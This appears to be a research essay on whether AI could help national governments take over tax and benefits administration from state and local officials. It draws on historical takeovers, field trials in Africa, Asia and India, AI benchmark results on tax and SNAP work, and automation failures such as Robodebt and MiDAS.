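| Voter registration, 1965 | Act of Congress | From applicants, in person | Federal civil servants | Lists sent to local officials |
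| SSI, 1974 | Act of Congress | From state and county files | Existing offices and 9,000 authorized hires | Treasury cheques |
| Bolsa Família, 2003 | Presidential decree, then a law | From municipal interviews | Mostly municipal | Cards from a federal bank |
| HealthCare.gov, 2013 | Act of Congress | From applicants, checked against federal records | Contractors and call centres | Subsidies paid to insurers |
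| Relief payments, 2020 | Act of Congress | From federal tax and benefit records | Existing tax staff | Mostly direct deposit |

The seven cases chosen here cannot show how often replacement succeeds. Six are American, and in all seven a government attempted the replacement. Officials who consider the cost of a takeover and drop the idea, as the Environmental Protection Agency did with vehicle testing, leave much less for historians to study, so the selection probably makes replacement look easier than it is. The cases are better evidence of what can go wrong, because the same problems came up in very different programmes.

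AI could not supply the legal authority, and obtaining it sometimes took longer than all the other steps. Congress waited eight years for the power to tax imports, then used it within a few months. Eight years also passed between *Prigg* and the law that created the commissioners. In six of the cases, the authority came from a constitution or the national legislature. Only Lula started by decree, which the Brazilian congress then had to approve.

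AI could help a good deal when the data already exist. Much of the trouble in 1973 came from copying paper files, matching names to Social Security numbers and writing to people whose details did not agree. AI can read scanned files and compare records, so it could have picked out many doubtful cases before the first cheque went out. It might also have helped the IRS find people who had filed no tax return. In 2020 the IRS used other data to write to about 9 million of them, but only in September, five months after the first payments. AI could do much less for people whose details were out of date or missing from every file. Brazil dealt with that problem by sending people to poor neighbourhoods to ask residents for their details.

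The largest savings from AI would be in office staff and programmers. In 1974 the Social Security Administration paid for enormous amounts of overtime, much of it to correct cases one by one, and AI could do part of that work. It could also write and test software much faster than the programmers of 1973, who needed 100 separate systems to handle the variety of state rules. It could not have replaced the marshals and soldiers in Boston. Whether it could have replaced the examiners of 1965 is less clear. Their work was mostly simple paperwork, but their presence meant that people whom the local registrar had turned away for years could go to an office in their own county and have a federal official register them.

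The Treasury can already send money to well over a hundred million bank accounts, so paying most benefits no longer requires AI or anything else new. People without an account are still harder to pay, as they were in 2020, when some recipients threw away their prepaid cards because the plain envelopes looked like junk mail.

National governments have often made up for missing staff and data by simplifying the task. Congress taxed cargoes because there were few ports to watch. In 1965 it suspended literacy tests for voters, so federal examiners had far less to check than local registrars had claimed to check. In 2020 it paid a standard amount based on old tax returns. SSI went badly partly because the agency agreed to reproduce so many of the states' variations. AI might make such simplification less necessary, since software that can handle fifty sets of rules costs less to build than it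 used to. A takeover that preserved each state's rules would also give residents less reason to object.

But the states could use the same tools. If AI had let them reprogram their unemployment systems in two weeks instead of six to eight months, Congress could have replaced each worker's actual wages in 2020 and left the states in charge.

AI could also have changed the bargaining of 1973. The states could hold out because the agency had a fixed deadline and could not finish its software until they decided. With AI, a federal agency could prepare and test versions of the software for all the likely choices before it announced a takeover. It would still need the recipients' names and circumstances, so a state seeking concessions would do better to delay handing over its files than to delay choosing its rules.

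## Field experiments that compare local officials with technology

Historians can show what went wrong when the federal government took over aid to the old and disabled in 1974, but not how the states would have done if they had kept the work. Randomized trials allow that kind of comparison. Researchers and a government randomly choose which neighbourhoods or districts get a new method, then compare the results with those in the rest. Since about 2008, economists have run a number of trials comparing local officials with outsiders or software. Most took place in low-income countries and dealt with property tax or payments to the poor.

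### Chiefs and state agents in Kananga

Kananga, a city of more than a million people in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, is the capital of Kasaï-Central province. In 2018 the provincial government wanted more revenue from its property tax. It could send agents from its tax ministry to collect the tax, or it could ask the city chiefs, respected residents who settle disputes and organize local road repairs. Neighbourhood elders choose the chiefs, who often serve for life and very rarely lose the post. In this they resemble the state and local officials whom an American president cannot dismiss, although the chiefs serve under a provincial government rather than a national one.

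For *Local Elites as State Capacity* (2021), Balán, Bergeron and colleagues worked with the province to assign 356 neighbourhoods at random. Agents collected the tax in 110 of them and chiefs in 111. The rules were otherwise the same. Collectors worked in pairs, going door to door to register every property and ask for the tax. They spent the rest of the month revisiting whichever households they chose. Their bonus averaged 30 percent of what they handed in. Most owners owed 3,000 Congolese francs, about $2.

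Agents got 6.3 percent of owners to pay and brought in about 182,200 francs ($121) per 1,000 properties. Chiefs got 9.5 percent to pay and brought in about 261,900 francs ($175), which is 44 percent more. The additional 79,600 francs came to roughly 2,500 for each of the 32 extra payers per 1,000 properties, a little under the standard charge because the province had given some owners a reduced rate. If the province cared only about revenue, *q* in the bargaining model would be about 0.7, because its agents could deliver about 70 percent of what the chiefs delivered.

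Chiefs collected more than agents only once collectors could choose which houses to revisit. Agents tended to return to the better-looking houses, while chiefs chose people who had cash and were willing to pay, some of whom lived in poor houses. Agents also did worse the farther they worked from their own homes. Chiefs did not make more visits than agents, and they do not seem to have been more persuasive, because they collected no more during registration, when everybody had to go from house to house in order. Agents could not make up the difference by visiting everyone again, because after about 20 days in a neighbourhood they cost the province more than they collected.

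In another 80 neighbourhoods, agents spent half a day with the chief before making their return visits. The chief went through the register and rated each owner's ability and willingness to pay on three-point scales. Balán and colleagues estimate that 5.2 percent of owners paid when agents worked alone, 7.4 percent when agents had the chief's ratings, and 9.8 percent when the chief collected. (These figures differ from those above because this comparison covers a different part of the campaign.) The consultation seems to have given agents about half of the chiefs' advantage, though the margin of error on the agents' improvement is nearly as large as the improvement.

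A government could store ratings like these and give them to software, so the centre can get at least some local knowledge. But the province got the ratings only because the chiefs agreed to the meetings, and the ratings would go out of date as people lost jobs or moved away. The province also didn't learn whatever else the chiefs knew.

On most measures, chiefs also took bribes from more households than agents did, by 1.6 to 3.1 percentage points, though one large survey found no difference. The typical bribe was 1,000 francs, and owners nearly always paid it instead of the tax. Balán and colleagues calculate that the province would prefer the agents only if it considered a dollar of bribes at least 15 times as important as a dollar of net revenue. They expect central collection to work better than collection by chiefs in the long run, as more people take jobs and open bank accounts that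 leave records.

In five other neighbourhoods, officials registered properties and handed out bills but told owners to pay at the ministry, and only 0.1 percent did. The sample was small, but the result suggests that a computer that calculated every bill in Kananga perfectly would have raised almost nothing unless somebody went to collect the money.

### Maps for tax collectors in Ghana

In the average Ghanaian district, only 27 percent of properties have a number on a named street, and fewer than half of the printed property tax bills reach the owner. In *Technology and Tax Capacity*, Dzansi, Jensen and colleagues (2022) tested a remedy with one local government, La Nkwantanang Madina, near Accra. The trial covered 8,120 homes and businesses, according to *Improving local tax collection through technology in Ghana* by J-PAL, a network of researchers who run such trials. Half of the collectors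 received a tablet with a map showing each property's location. The other half kept the manual system, according to IGC's *The promise and pitfall of technology*. Both groups started with stacks of bills of similar value.

Collectors with tablets delivered 27 percent more bills. They also brought in 103 percent more money, which surprised the researchers because the tablets' map contained nothing about who was likely to pay. Surveys of collectors and households suggest that the tablets saved time on finding houses, and that collectors used this time to visit owners and talk with them for longer. Over the campaign, they seem to have learned who had money and concentrated on those households.

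Dzansi and colleagues modelled how a collector divides the working day between delivering bills, learning about owners and collecting. In the model, the tablet raises revenue by 77 percent, but by only 46 percent if collectors must divide their time as they did before. About 40 percent of the modelled gain therefore comes from how collectors chose to use the time they saved. Some also used that time for their own benefit, and bribes rose in the areas with tablets, as the researchers acknowledge in VoxEU's *Technology and local state capacity*.

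Chiefs in Kananga already knew their neighbours, while collectors in Madina acquired similar knowledge in a few months, once they could find the houses. The software made the collectors' work more valuable to the government but did not help the government manage without them. In the bargaining model, that increases officials' leverage.

### Valuing houses and choosing audits in Senegal

Senegal taxes property according to the rent it could earn, but most rental agreements in Dakar, the capital, are informal, and the tax office has no reliable rent records. Its field staff have traditionally asked the occupants or guessed. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) compared this practice with two formulas during the country's first digital property census, most of which took place between 2021 and 2023. They randomly assigned the methods across 94 neighbourhoods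 with about 41,600 properties.

In half of the neighbourhoods, staff estimated each property's rent themselves. In the others, they entered 18 features visible from the street, such as the type of wall covering and the state of the fence, and software calculated a value from these and satellite measurements without showing them the result. The researchers also valued properties in the same neighbourhoods with a second formula that used only location, floor area and number of storeys and needed nothing from the field staff. They judged all three methods against estimates by licensed valuers for 2,289 of the properties.

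The formula that relied partly on field staff had an average error 45 percent smaller than the staff's own estimates, and the formula that did without them had an error 56 percent smaller. The second formula did better because staff had entered many features wrongly, especially the wall covering. The formulas also distributed the tax more fairly. By law, the tax on the most expensive fifth of properties should have been 8.6 percent of their yearly rental value. It would have been 1.7 percent under the staff's estimates and 6.6 percent under the second formula. When staff used their own judgment, which staff member visited accounted for 34 percent of the variation in errors, compared with 9 percent when they only entered features.

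The one advantage of using staff was that they were less likely to overvalue the cheapest houses, particularly when they had met the owner or found a tenant who could tell them the rent. Knebelmann and colleagues suggest that a government worried about overcharging poor owners could let staff value the cheapest fifth of properties and use the second formula for the rest.

Corruption does not seem to explain the staff's mistakes. They undervalued expensive houses in the field, and did the same when researchers showed them photographs, with no owner there to offer a bribe. They knew too little about the market. The tax office had hired them temporarily, trained them for four days, and moved them from one neighbourhood to the next, whereas the average chief in Kananga had held the post for ten years. Local officials do not necessarily know their area well, and software can more easily replace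 those who don't.

The formulas also depended on human knowledge. The researchers calibrated them on 4,916 valuations by licensed experts, who charge ten times as much per day as field staff. The state could not afford to send an expert to every house, but it could pay experts to value a sample and use the formulas to extend their judgment to the whole city. This works for rents because similar houses in the same neighbourhood rent for similar amounts. It would work less well for predicting which of two neighbours is about to pay a tax bill. Staff also still had to visit each property in Dakar to find out who owned it.

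A second trial with the same tax administration had almost the opposite result. Inspectors normally choose which firms to audit. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats* (Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues, 2025), they chose half of a year's audits, and a formula selected the rest by scoring each firm's risk of evasion. The study's data included tax returns, customs records and government payments to firms (Brockmeyer, Bachas and colleagues, 2026, *Reproducibility package for Algorithms And Bureaucrats*). Inspectors were 17 percentage points less likely to carry out the formula's audits than their own. The formula's audits detected 47 percent less evasion, gave worse value for money and did not reduce corruption.

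The size of this effect is uncertain because the estimate has changed between versions of the research. In another version, Bachas and colleagues put the loss in detected evasion at 89 percent. Brockmeyer's *How to Target Enforcement at Scale?*, a 2024 summary, reported that the two methods detected similar amounts of evasion and that the formula's audits were faster. In each version, inspectors were more likely to carry out the audits they had chosen themselves.

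Differences in data and in officials' skill help explain why a formula beat officials at valuing houses but lost to them at choosing audits. Knebelmann and colleagues point out that they could train their formulas on correct answers, because experts had valued thousands of houses. Nobody had a list of how much tax each Senegalese firm had evaded, so the audit formula had to rely on general rules about what makes a firm suspicious. It was also compared with highly skilled inspectors. Bachas and colleagues estimate that even a machine-learning system would have detected only moderately more evasion than their simple formula, partly because the records were limited. The same records would probably have limited a more capable AI too.

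### Deciding who is poor in Indonesia and Togo

Governments that give money to the poor often have no record of anyone's income. They can ask neighbours who is poor, or predict income from things that are easier to observe. *Targeting the Poor* (Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues, 2012) compared these approaches in 640 Indonesian villages. In some, surveyors recorded 49 facts about each household, such as its assets and the members' education and jobs, and a formula predicted how much it consumed. In others, villagers ranked everyone from richest to poorest. A third group combined the two methods. The households identified as poorest received a single payment of about $3, according to J-PAL's *Effectively Targeting Anti-Poverty Programs in Indonesia*.

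The formula was somewhat better at finding people who lived on less than $2 a day. It misclassified about 30 percent of households, while the villagers misclassified about 33 percent, a difference too small to have much effect on poverty in a typical programme. Alatas and colleagues found that the gap arose because the villagers had a different idea of poverty from the government's, not because village leaders favoured certain households. Villagers were also more satisfied when they chose the recipients themselves. However, the payment was only $3, so leaders had little reason to cheat, and a larger one might have tempted them more.

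When local people choose who gets aid, they partly decide what the aid is for. A national government that replaces them with a formula gets to define poverty itself, even if the formula is hardly more accurate than they were. This could matter to a president who disagrees with a state about who deserves help.

During the pandemic, Togo identified poor people without asking villagers or local officials to rank them. The government had no register of poor households, so it used satellite images and survey data to find the poorest areas, and a machine-learning system to predict from phone use which phone users there were poorest. It paid those people through mobile money. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) evaluated the system by comparing its choices with survey data on people's poverty, rather than by running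 a randomized trial. They found that it wrongly excluded 4 to 21 percent fewer poor people than the geographic methods the government had considered, but 9 to 35 percent more than methods that would have needed a full national register.

Togo's programme came closer to replacing local officials than any of the trials did, since software selected the recipients and a phone network delivered the money. But Aiken and colleagues did not test how well village leaders would have chosen. The software could not select people without a phone, and training it required interviewers to survey thousands of households.

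### Going around and watching officials in India

India guarantees rural households up to 100 days a year of paid work on public projects. The national government pays most of the cost, and village councils run many of the projects. In the state of Bihar, the money used to pass through district offices and then block offices, which each cover a group of villages, before it reached the councils. In 2012 the state tried a different system in randomly chosen blocks. A village council entered the workers' names and the wages owed in a central database, and the state sent the council that exact sum without going through district or block officials.

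Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2020) found in *E-governance, Accountability, and Leakage in Public Programs* that spending fell by 24 percent while employment did not fall, so the money saved had probably never reached workers. Official records listed fewer fake households, and programme officials' personal wealth dropped by 10 percent, but wages arrived later. When the national government introduced a similar system across the country, spending fell by 19 percent and stayed lower.

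This trial took control over money away from two levels of government, which none of the African trials attempted. Officials at those levels had done little except give permission, so a database could easily replace them. The village councils were much harder to bypass because somebody had to organize the work and report who had turned up. Brazil kept municipalities in Bolsa Família for a similar reason when it cut out the governors.

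Another experiment tested whether technology can control the last step, when somebody hands over the cash. In Andhra Pradesh, village officials and post offices had been paying wages and pensions. The state began giving recipients cards linked to their fingerprints, which they used to collect the money from a bank's agent. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2016), in *Building State Capacity*, randomized the order in which 157 subdistricts with about 19 million people received the system. Workers spent about a fifth less time collecting their wages and were paid sooner, and the share of wage money that went missing fell by about 40 percent. The state achieved this even though, after two years, only about half of the payments in the chosen subdistricts used the new system.

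Stricter checks can also deny help to people who are entitled to it. In *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, the same three economists studied fingerprint checks for subsidized food in a trial covering 15 million people in the state of Jharkhand. The checks alone did not reduce theft, and households that had not previously linked an identity number to their ration card lost about a tenth of the food they had been getting.

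The state government of Telangana, in India, used phone calls to monitor local officials, not to replace them. Local agricultural officers were handing out the state's cheques to farmers. In randomly chosen areas, the state told the officers that a call centre would telephone farmers to ask whether their cheques had arrived. Muralidharan, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report in *Improving Last-Mile Service Delivery Using Phone-Based Monitoring* that this reduced the number of farmers who did not receive their cheques by 7.8 percent. The calls cost less than four cents for each extra dollar delivered, and AI that can hold a telephone conversation could make them cheaper. But Telangana was monitoring its own employees, which the US federal government would not be doing if it monitored county caseworkers in Ohio.

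### How officials resisted

Software that decides what officials should do next has little effect if they don't do it, and Senegal's tax inspectors could leave many of the audit formula's cases undone without campaigning against it. They may have distrusted its choices, preferred their own or found the firms hard to audit. The research does not show how much of the 17-point gap was deliberate.

In Andhra Pradesh, the resistance was political. Local officials who had been taking a share of the wages complained about the cards, and their complaints reached the state's leaders more easily than labourers' views did. The government considered abandoning the programme, but survey data from Muralidharan and his colleagues, showing that about nine in ten recipients preferred the cards, helped persuade it to continue.

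Officials can also defeat a monitoring system by changing the rules around it. In the Indian state of Rajasthan, a charity recorded government nurses' attendance, and the local health administration agreed to punish those who were absent most often. Banerjee, Duflo and Glennerster (2008), in *Putting a Band-Aid on a Corpse*, found that attendance improved sharply at first. Then the administration let nurses claim more and more "exempt days", when they did not have to be at the clinic. After about 18 months, the monitoring no longer had any effect. The records were still accurate, but the nurses' supervisors were excusing most absences.

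The field staff in Dakar, by contrast, supported using an algorithm to value houses. They were temporary workers, and the photograph test suggests that few of them had been selling low valuations, so they had little to lose. In a survey experiment, Knebelmann and colleagues found that taxpayers were equally willing to pay a bill whether an official or an algorithm had set it.

### What the technology took over

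| Place and task | What the technology did | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Madina: collecting property tax | Located each property | Delivered bills, learned who could pay, collected |
| Dakar: valuing property | Estimated the rent | Valued a sample for the formula, visited properties to identify owners |
| Senegal: auditing firms | Chose half of the firms | Carried out the audits |
| Indonesia: choosing aid recipients | Predicted consumption | Recorded 49 facts about each household |
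| Togo: choosing aid recipients | Predicted poverty from phone use, sent the money | Surveyed households to train the system |
| Bihar: funding public works | Sent money directly to village councils | Organized the work, reported who had done it |
| Andhra Pradesh: paying wages and pensions | Checked fingerprints | Handed over the cash |

Software clearly did better than local staff only at estimating rents in Dakar, where the staff knew little and experts could supply correct answers. In Indonesia it was about as good as the neighbours. In Madina it helped collectors gather local knowledge that it lacked. The gains in Bihar and Andhra Pradesh came mainly because the technology made it harder to steal, and had little to do with knowledge.

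### From these trials to AI and political power

The officials in these trials never had the chance to bargain, so the trials do not measure leverage. In Kananga the researchers paid chiefs and agents at the same rates to make the comparison fair. Outside an experiment, the chiefs might have asked for more. After paying a 30 percent bonus, the province kept about 128 francs per property from agents and 183 from chiefs. It could have raised the chiefs' bonus to about 51 percent and still been no worse off than with agents, leaving aside bribes, transport and the small fee for registering each house. That is roughly the most the chiefs could have won. The limit would be lower if the province already had the chiefs' ratings of every household, so a chief has good reason to refuse the half-day meeting. Bergeron, Kabue Ngindu and Tourek have since used the same random assignment to study whether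 collecting taxes changes how accountable chiefs are to residents, rather than how much leverage they have over the province.

Several of the trials also compared a government's own employees with its software. The staff in Dakar and the inspectors who chose audits worked for Senegal's national tax administration, not for a city. The trials' results show whether software can do the job, but a national government would face a different kind of resistance if it tried to take that job from an elected mayor.

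Rich countries differ from these places in some ways that favor software and others that favor local officials. The American and German governments hold far more records than the province of Kasaï-Central, so their software would start with a great advantage. But an American county clerk has legal protection and a professional staff, and probably knows more about the job than a temporary worker with four days of training. The large gains in Bihar and Andhra Pradesh came from reducing theft, and an American food aid office that pays recipients electronically gives caseworkers fewer chances to steal.

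Even the newest papers tested simple tools. Knebelmann and colleagues published the current version of their paper in April 2026, but the Dakar census ended in 2023, and their formulas came from elastic-net regression, a statistical method from 2005. The Senegalese audit trial applied a risk score to records from before 2022. None of these experiments tested a large language model or an AI agent. Such a system could have interviewed the chiefs by telephone, or used photographs to catch many of the wall coverings that were recorded wrongly in Dakar, but it could not have identified firms hiding income that appeared in no record.

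Most of the trials were also short. Collectors in Kananga had one month in each neighbourhood, and Dakar's field staff first used the new software during the census. The health administration in Rajasthan made accurate monitoring useless within eighteen months, so a trial that ends after a few months may miss much of the resistance that a permanent system would face.

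## How well AI does tax and benefits work, in tests and in use

The software in Senegal and Togo did one narrow job, such as estimating a rent or predicting who was poor. A caseworker or tax clerk reads the documents, notices what is missing, asks for it, applies the rules and writes a decision. Large language models can attempt all of these steps, and researchers have recently built tests that simulate them.

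### Tax returns

In *TaxCalcBench* (2025), an early test, the tax software company Column Tax gave four models every relevant fact about invented taxpayers and told them to calculate each one's federal return. It then compared the results with those of a conventional tax program. In July 2025 the best model got fewer than a third of the returns right.

*TaxLab*, from DAPLab at Columbia University, tests much newer models on something closer to a tax preparer's job. The model gets some of the taxpayer's facts, a library of official guidance and a blank workbook. It must work out which facts are missing and ask a simulated taxpayer, who answers only the exact question. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did best of the nine models, getting every checked field right on 64.0 percent of returns. Claude Fable 5.1, also from Anthropic, most often reached the right final outcome, on 81.8 percent of returns.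 The second figure is higher because a return can have the right total despite a wrong entry.

The two tests use different cases and scoring, so their scores are not directly comparable. But TaxLab is harder in an important way, because the model has to find some of the facts. Even so, the best models do far better on it than their predecessors did when given all the facts. The 55 cases cover 63 tax issues, and models would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary returns, most of which report wages and claim the standard deduction.

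A tax agency could use conventional software, rather than a language model, to calculate the tax. DAPLab derived its correct returns from 3,142 coded rules, each of which an accountant had checked against the law. AI could question the taxpayer and read the documents. Together, the two would do much of the desk work of a clerk in a German Land tax office, although TaxLab tests only American law.

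Some of the models' apparent mistakes come from errors in the tests. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) audited a 300-case tax test and revised 27 of the reference answers, because the program that produced them had let one line of the tax form fall below zero. The correction could raise or lower a model's score by as much as nine percentage points.

### Food aid rules

Food aid is harder to test because the rules differ between states, and a local office's practices can affect the answer. Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026) contains 459 situations where someone needs help with SNAP. One AI model plays the client, and a second answers with access to web search. A third grades the answer against a list of about seven criteria that SNAP specialists approved. In October 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, met 76.93 percent of the criteria, up from 68.1 percent for its predecessor,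 Claude Opus 4.8. Claude Opus 5.5 is newer than Opus 5 but met only 70.64 percent.

Models improved far more when they could ask follow-up questions than when they could search the web. In the original study of twelve models, the average score rose from 28.2 to 52.7 percent when models could hold a conversation, and to 32.7 percent when they could search but not converse. Models did about as well on questions from states where counties run the programme as on those from other states.

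The models did worst where the answer depended on an office's unpublished procedures. In one example, a client wanted to know how long unused benefits stay on a Missouri card after a case closes. Federal rules let a state remove them either nine months after issuing them or after nine months without activity. The model could not find out which rule Missouri follows, because the state does not publish it and keeps its policy memos behind a password. The model told the client to plan for the stricter rule.

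Vals AI concludes that AI is held back in this work mainly because state agencies hold the manuals, notices and training materials it needs. States could withhold these materials, but probably not for long, because a manual contains no personal information for privacy law to protect, and a retired caseworker could explain much of what is in it.

The scores measure how well AI advises clients, which is not quite the same as deciding their cases. They may also be slightly too low, because when the AI marker was checked against the specialists' own marking, it differed on about one criterion in five and was more often too strict than too lenient.

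### Knowing when to wait

A caseworker also has to recognize when there is too little information to decide. Afane, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Decide*, tested AI on this with 250 questions about unemployment insurance in Colorado. The state gave them access to its staff training materials. In 56 percent of the questions, the researchers had left out a fact that the law makes essential, so the right response was to ask for it.

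Four AI systems from late 2025 got between 84 and 90 percent of the complete cases right. On the incomplete ones they averaged 15 percent, because they usually made a decision despite the missing facts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused benefits in 68 percent of the incomplete cases, although none of them contained a reason for refusal. Telling the models not to decide when facts were missing helped, but it made some of them too cautious. With that instruction, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 improved from 30 to 90 percent on the incomplete cases but fell from 85 to 68 percent on the complete ones.

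Afane and colleagues then split the job into steps. One AI agent listed the facts that the law required, a second looked for each of them in the file, and a third reviewed the result before anyone could decide. With this setup, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 89 percent of both kinds of case right. The models are now a year old, and TaxLab suggests that newer ones are better at requesting missing information. But the result shows that two governments could buy the same AI and get very different decisions from it, depending on how they set it up.

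### Government occupations in GDPval

GDPval is a broader test of office work that OpenAI introduced in 2025. Its 1,320 tasks span 44 occupations, and each produces something like a report or a spreadsheet. According to Epoch AI, a research organization, an expert in the occupation compares the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. When the test came out, the best model won or tied in just under half of these comparisons. By April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had reached 84.9 percent, according to LLM Reference's *GDPval*.

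This is rapid progress but weak evidence about how well AI does caseworkers' work. The government occupations OpenAI chose are recreation workers, compliance officers, police supervisors, administrative services managers, and child, family and school social workers. Nobody in the sample assesses taxes or decides claims for food aid. The 84.9 percent figure also combines all 44 occupations. And an expert may prefer a well-argued report with a small error, whereas a small error in a benefit calculation means somebody receives the wrong amount.

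### A trial with Colorado's adjudicators

Few researchers have measured what happens when a benefits office uses a language model. Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) came close in *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*. They worked with the same Colorado agency on a tool for adjudicators, the officials who decide unemployment claims. The tool read the worker's and the employer's accounts of why a job had ended and drafted questions for them. Eight adjudicators worked through 200 old claims, using the tool only in some weeks. Senior staff and members of the agency's quality team then compared the questionnaires without knowing which had been written with the tool.

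All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, but it saved them an average of only four seconds per questionnaire, which could easily have been chance, and the reviewers saw no overall improvement in quality. The reviewers preferred the AI's unedited drafts to the questionnaires the agency had originally sent, by 54 percent to 31 percent, though based on only 90 comparisons. Magesh and colleagues suggest that the adjudicators in the trial were unusually good, or took more care than they would with a backlog waiting. If the agency had only surveyed its staff, or only compared the AI with its past work, it would have judged the tool a clear success.

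The model was small and old, a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, because the agency would not let claimants' records leave its own computers. A current model would probably write better questions. But many governments face the same restriction, and the best models in the published tests usually run on their sellers' computers.

### Robodebt, MiDAS and Indiana

Governments automated benefits long before language models existed, sometimes with terrible results. The Australian government's scheme to recover overpaid benefits, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019. It compared the fortnightly earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with their yearly income in tax records. To make the two comparable, it divided the yearly figure by 26. Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme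 would average her income to A$1,000 for every fortnight of the year, so she appeared to have hidden earnings while she was unemployed. If she could not find her old payslips, the agency could treat the average as proof of a debt.

Previously, a person had usually checked such cases and asked employers for the real figures. The government lawyers who saw the plan in 2014 advised that averaging did not fit the law. Members of the appeals tribunal later overturned individual debts for the same reason. Those rulings stayed unpublished, and the government neither challenged them nor stopped averaging. It conceded the point in court only in November 2019. In 2021, a federal judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.73 billion from about 433,000 people.

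Michigan made a similar mistake. From 2013 to 2015, its unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to look for fraud. It spread a worker's quarterly wages evenly over the weeks of the quarter, then flagged any mismatch with the worker's weekly claims as suspicious. It sent a questionnaire, often to an online account the person no longer used, and treated a failure to reply as an admission. The agency then demanded repayment plus a penalty of four times the amount. According to Magesh and colleagues, more than 20,000 people were falsely accused, and the largest fines were $100,000. The state's first review found that 93 percent of some 22,000 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Adding a person did not solve the problem, since a later review found that 44 percent of the findings in which staff had played some part were also wrong.

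In Indiana the computers decided much less. In 2006 the state signed a ten-year contract worth about $1.3 billion with a group of companies led by IBM, which moved applications for food stamps, Medicaid and cash assistance from county caseworkers to call centres and a central document system. Nobody was responsible for a particular family any longer. Documents went missing, and staff closed cases for "failure to cooperate" when one had not reached the file. The political scientist Virginia Eubanks reports in *Automating Inequality* (2018) that the state's combined error rate for food stamps rose from 5.9 percent in 2006 to 19.4 percent in 2008, mostly because the state was wrongly turning people away. The state cancelled the contract in 2009, and the courts eventually ordered IBM to pay it $78 million.

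| System | What better AI could fix | What it could not fix |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Notice uneven earnings, read payslips, ask employers for dates | An unlawful rule, the burden on people to disprove a debt |
| MiDAS | Tell a likely misunderstanding from a likely fraud | Notices that nobody read, penalties before a hearing |
| Indiana | Match documents to files, tell applicants what was missing | The loss of a caseworker who knew the family, a contract that rewarded speed |

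Robodebt and MiDAS used simple arithmetic, so they are poor evidence of what a language model would do. Any competent model would detect that a yearly total cannot show when somebody was working. But it might not have been able to act on this, because it would have been carrying out a policy that officials had chosen partly to recover money. A more capable system might have made the letters more persuasive and the debts harder to contest.

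National and state governments are both among those at fault. The national government ran Robodebt from start to finish, with no local official between it and the people who received the letters.

### What federal agencies have done with AI since 2025

No federal agency appears to have used AI to take over work that American states do for it. Federal agencies use AI inside their own programmes and, increasingly, to check the states' work.

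Most federal agencies outside defence and intelligence have to publish a yearly list of their AI uses. The 2024 lists had more than 1,700 entries in total, and the 2025 lists, published early in 2026, were longer. The lists show what a system is for and whether an agency has started using it, but they seldom include its error rate.

The Social Security Administration comes closest to using AI in a job it shares with states. For well over a decade it has used a statistical model to pick out disability claims likely to succeed, so that state examiners can review them first. It also uses AI to flag possible errors in disability decisions and to group similar claims for review. State examiners still make the first medical decision. The agency went further in its own offices in 2025, when it set out to cut its staff from about 57,000 to 50,000 and had an AI agent handle more of its telephone calls.

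The IRS lost about a quarter of its staff in the first half of 2025. It already used AI to help choose which large partnerships to audit and to answer simple questions from taxpayers, and it has since given AI tools to more of its employees. GAO found that in the 2026 filing season the IRS still processed about 98 percent of the 177 million returns it received, the same share as the year before. But it took longer to process paper returns, answered fewer phone calls and kept callers waiting longer. It also delayed millions of refunds to people who had not provided bank details, because the government was phasing out paper cheques.

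This is a rough test of how far a tax agency can shrink before its work suffers. The results came more from ordinary software than from AI. TIGTA (2026), the inspector general for the tax system, reported that taxpayers had filed 99 percent of individual returns electronically by the end of February, so most returns reached the agency in a form its computers could process without a clerk. The services that needed people got worse. GAO had warned in March of severe risks to the agency's future operations.

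Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people, has gone further in letting AI affect decisions. Since January 2026, private companies in six states have used AI to screen requests for certain treatments before Medicare pays for them, though a clinician must confirm any refusal. State governments have no part in this. The screening shows what a federal health agency is willing to do with AI when it has legal authority over the decision.

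### The demand for states' food aid records

The Department of Agriculture pays for SNAP benefits but has never kept a full list of the people who receive them. In May 2025 it told the states to hand over recipients' names, Social Security numbers, dates of birth, addresses and benefit amounts, going back to January 2020. It said it wanted to find fraud and people claiming in more than one state. More than half the states complied. About twenty others sued, arguing that federal law restricts what the department may do with such records and that the department might pass them to immigration agents. In October they won a court order that temporarily protected their SNAP funding.

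Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins announced that records from the complying states showed about 186,000 dead people on the rolls and 500,000 people receiving benefits twice. The department did not publish its analysis. Matches like these still need to be investigated. A dead person may still be on the list because the family has not reported the death or a clerk mistyped a number. Mistaken numbers caused the same problem when the Social Security Administration took over the states' files in 1973. State or county staff have to check each match, so this process gives them more work before it saves any.

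A federal list of recipients would make it easier for Washington to replace state administrators. An AI system can use the names, addresses and payments on such a list to find people enrolled in two states. But to check whether a family's benefit is correct, it would also need the payslips, rent agreements and interview notes that caseworkers rely on, and most of these remain in state files.

Under a 2025 budget law, a state that makes mistakes in 6 percent or more of its SNAP spending, counting both overpayments and underpayments, must pay part of the cost of the benefits from October 2027. The charge starts at 5 percent of the benefits and rises with the error rate, and for some states it could exceed a billion dollars a year. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated how AI might help states avoid the charge by checking each case before the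 first payment. In the simulation, choosing cases to check by a statistical risk score alone cost about seven times as much as combining the score with AI that pointed to specific discrepancies.

The simulation assumed the AI's accuracy rather than measuring it. In the main version, the AI catches 80 percent of the mistakes visible in a file, and 80 percent of its warnings are correct. It misses anything that leaves no trace in the file, such as a job the applicant never mentioned. Still, the advantage remained when Chohlas-Wood varied the assumptions.

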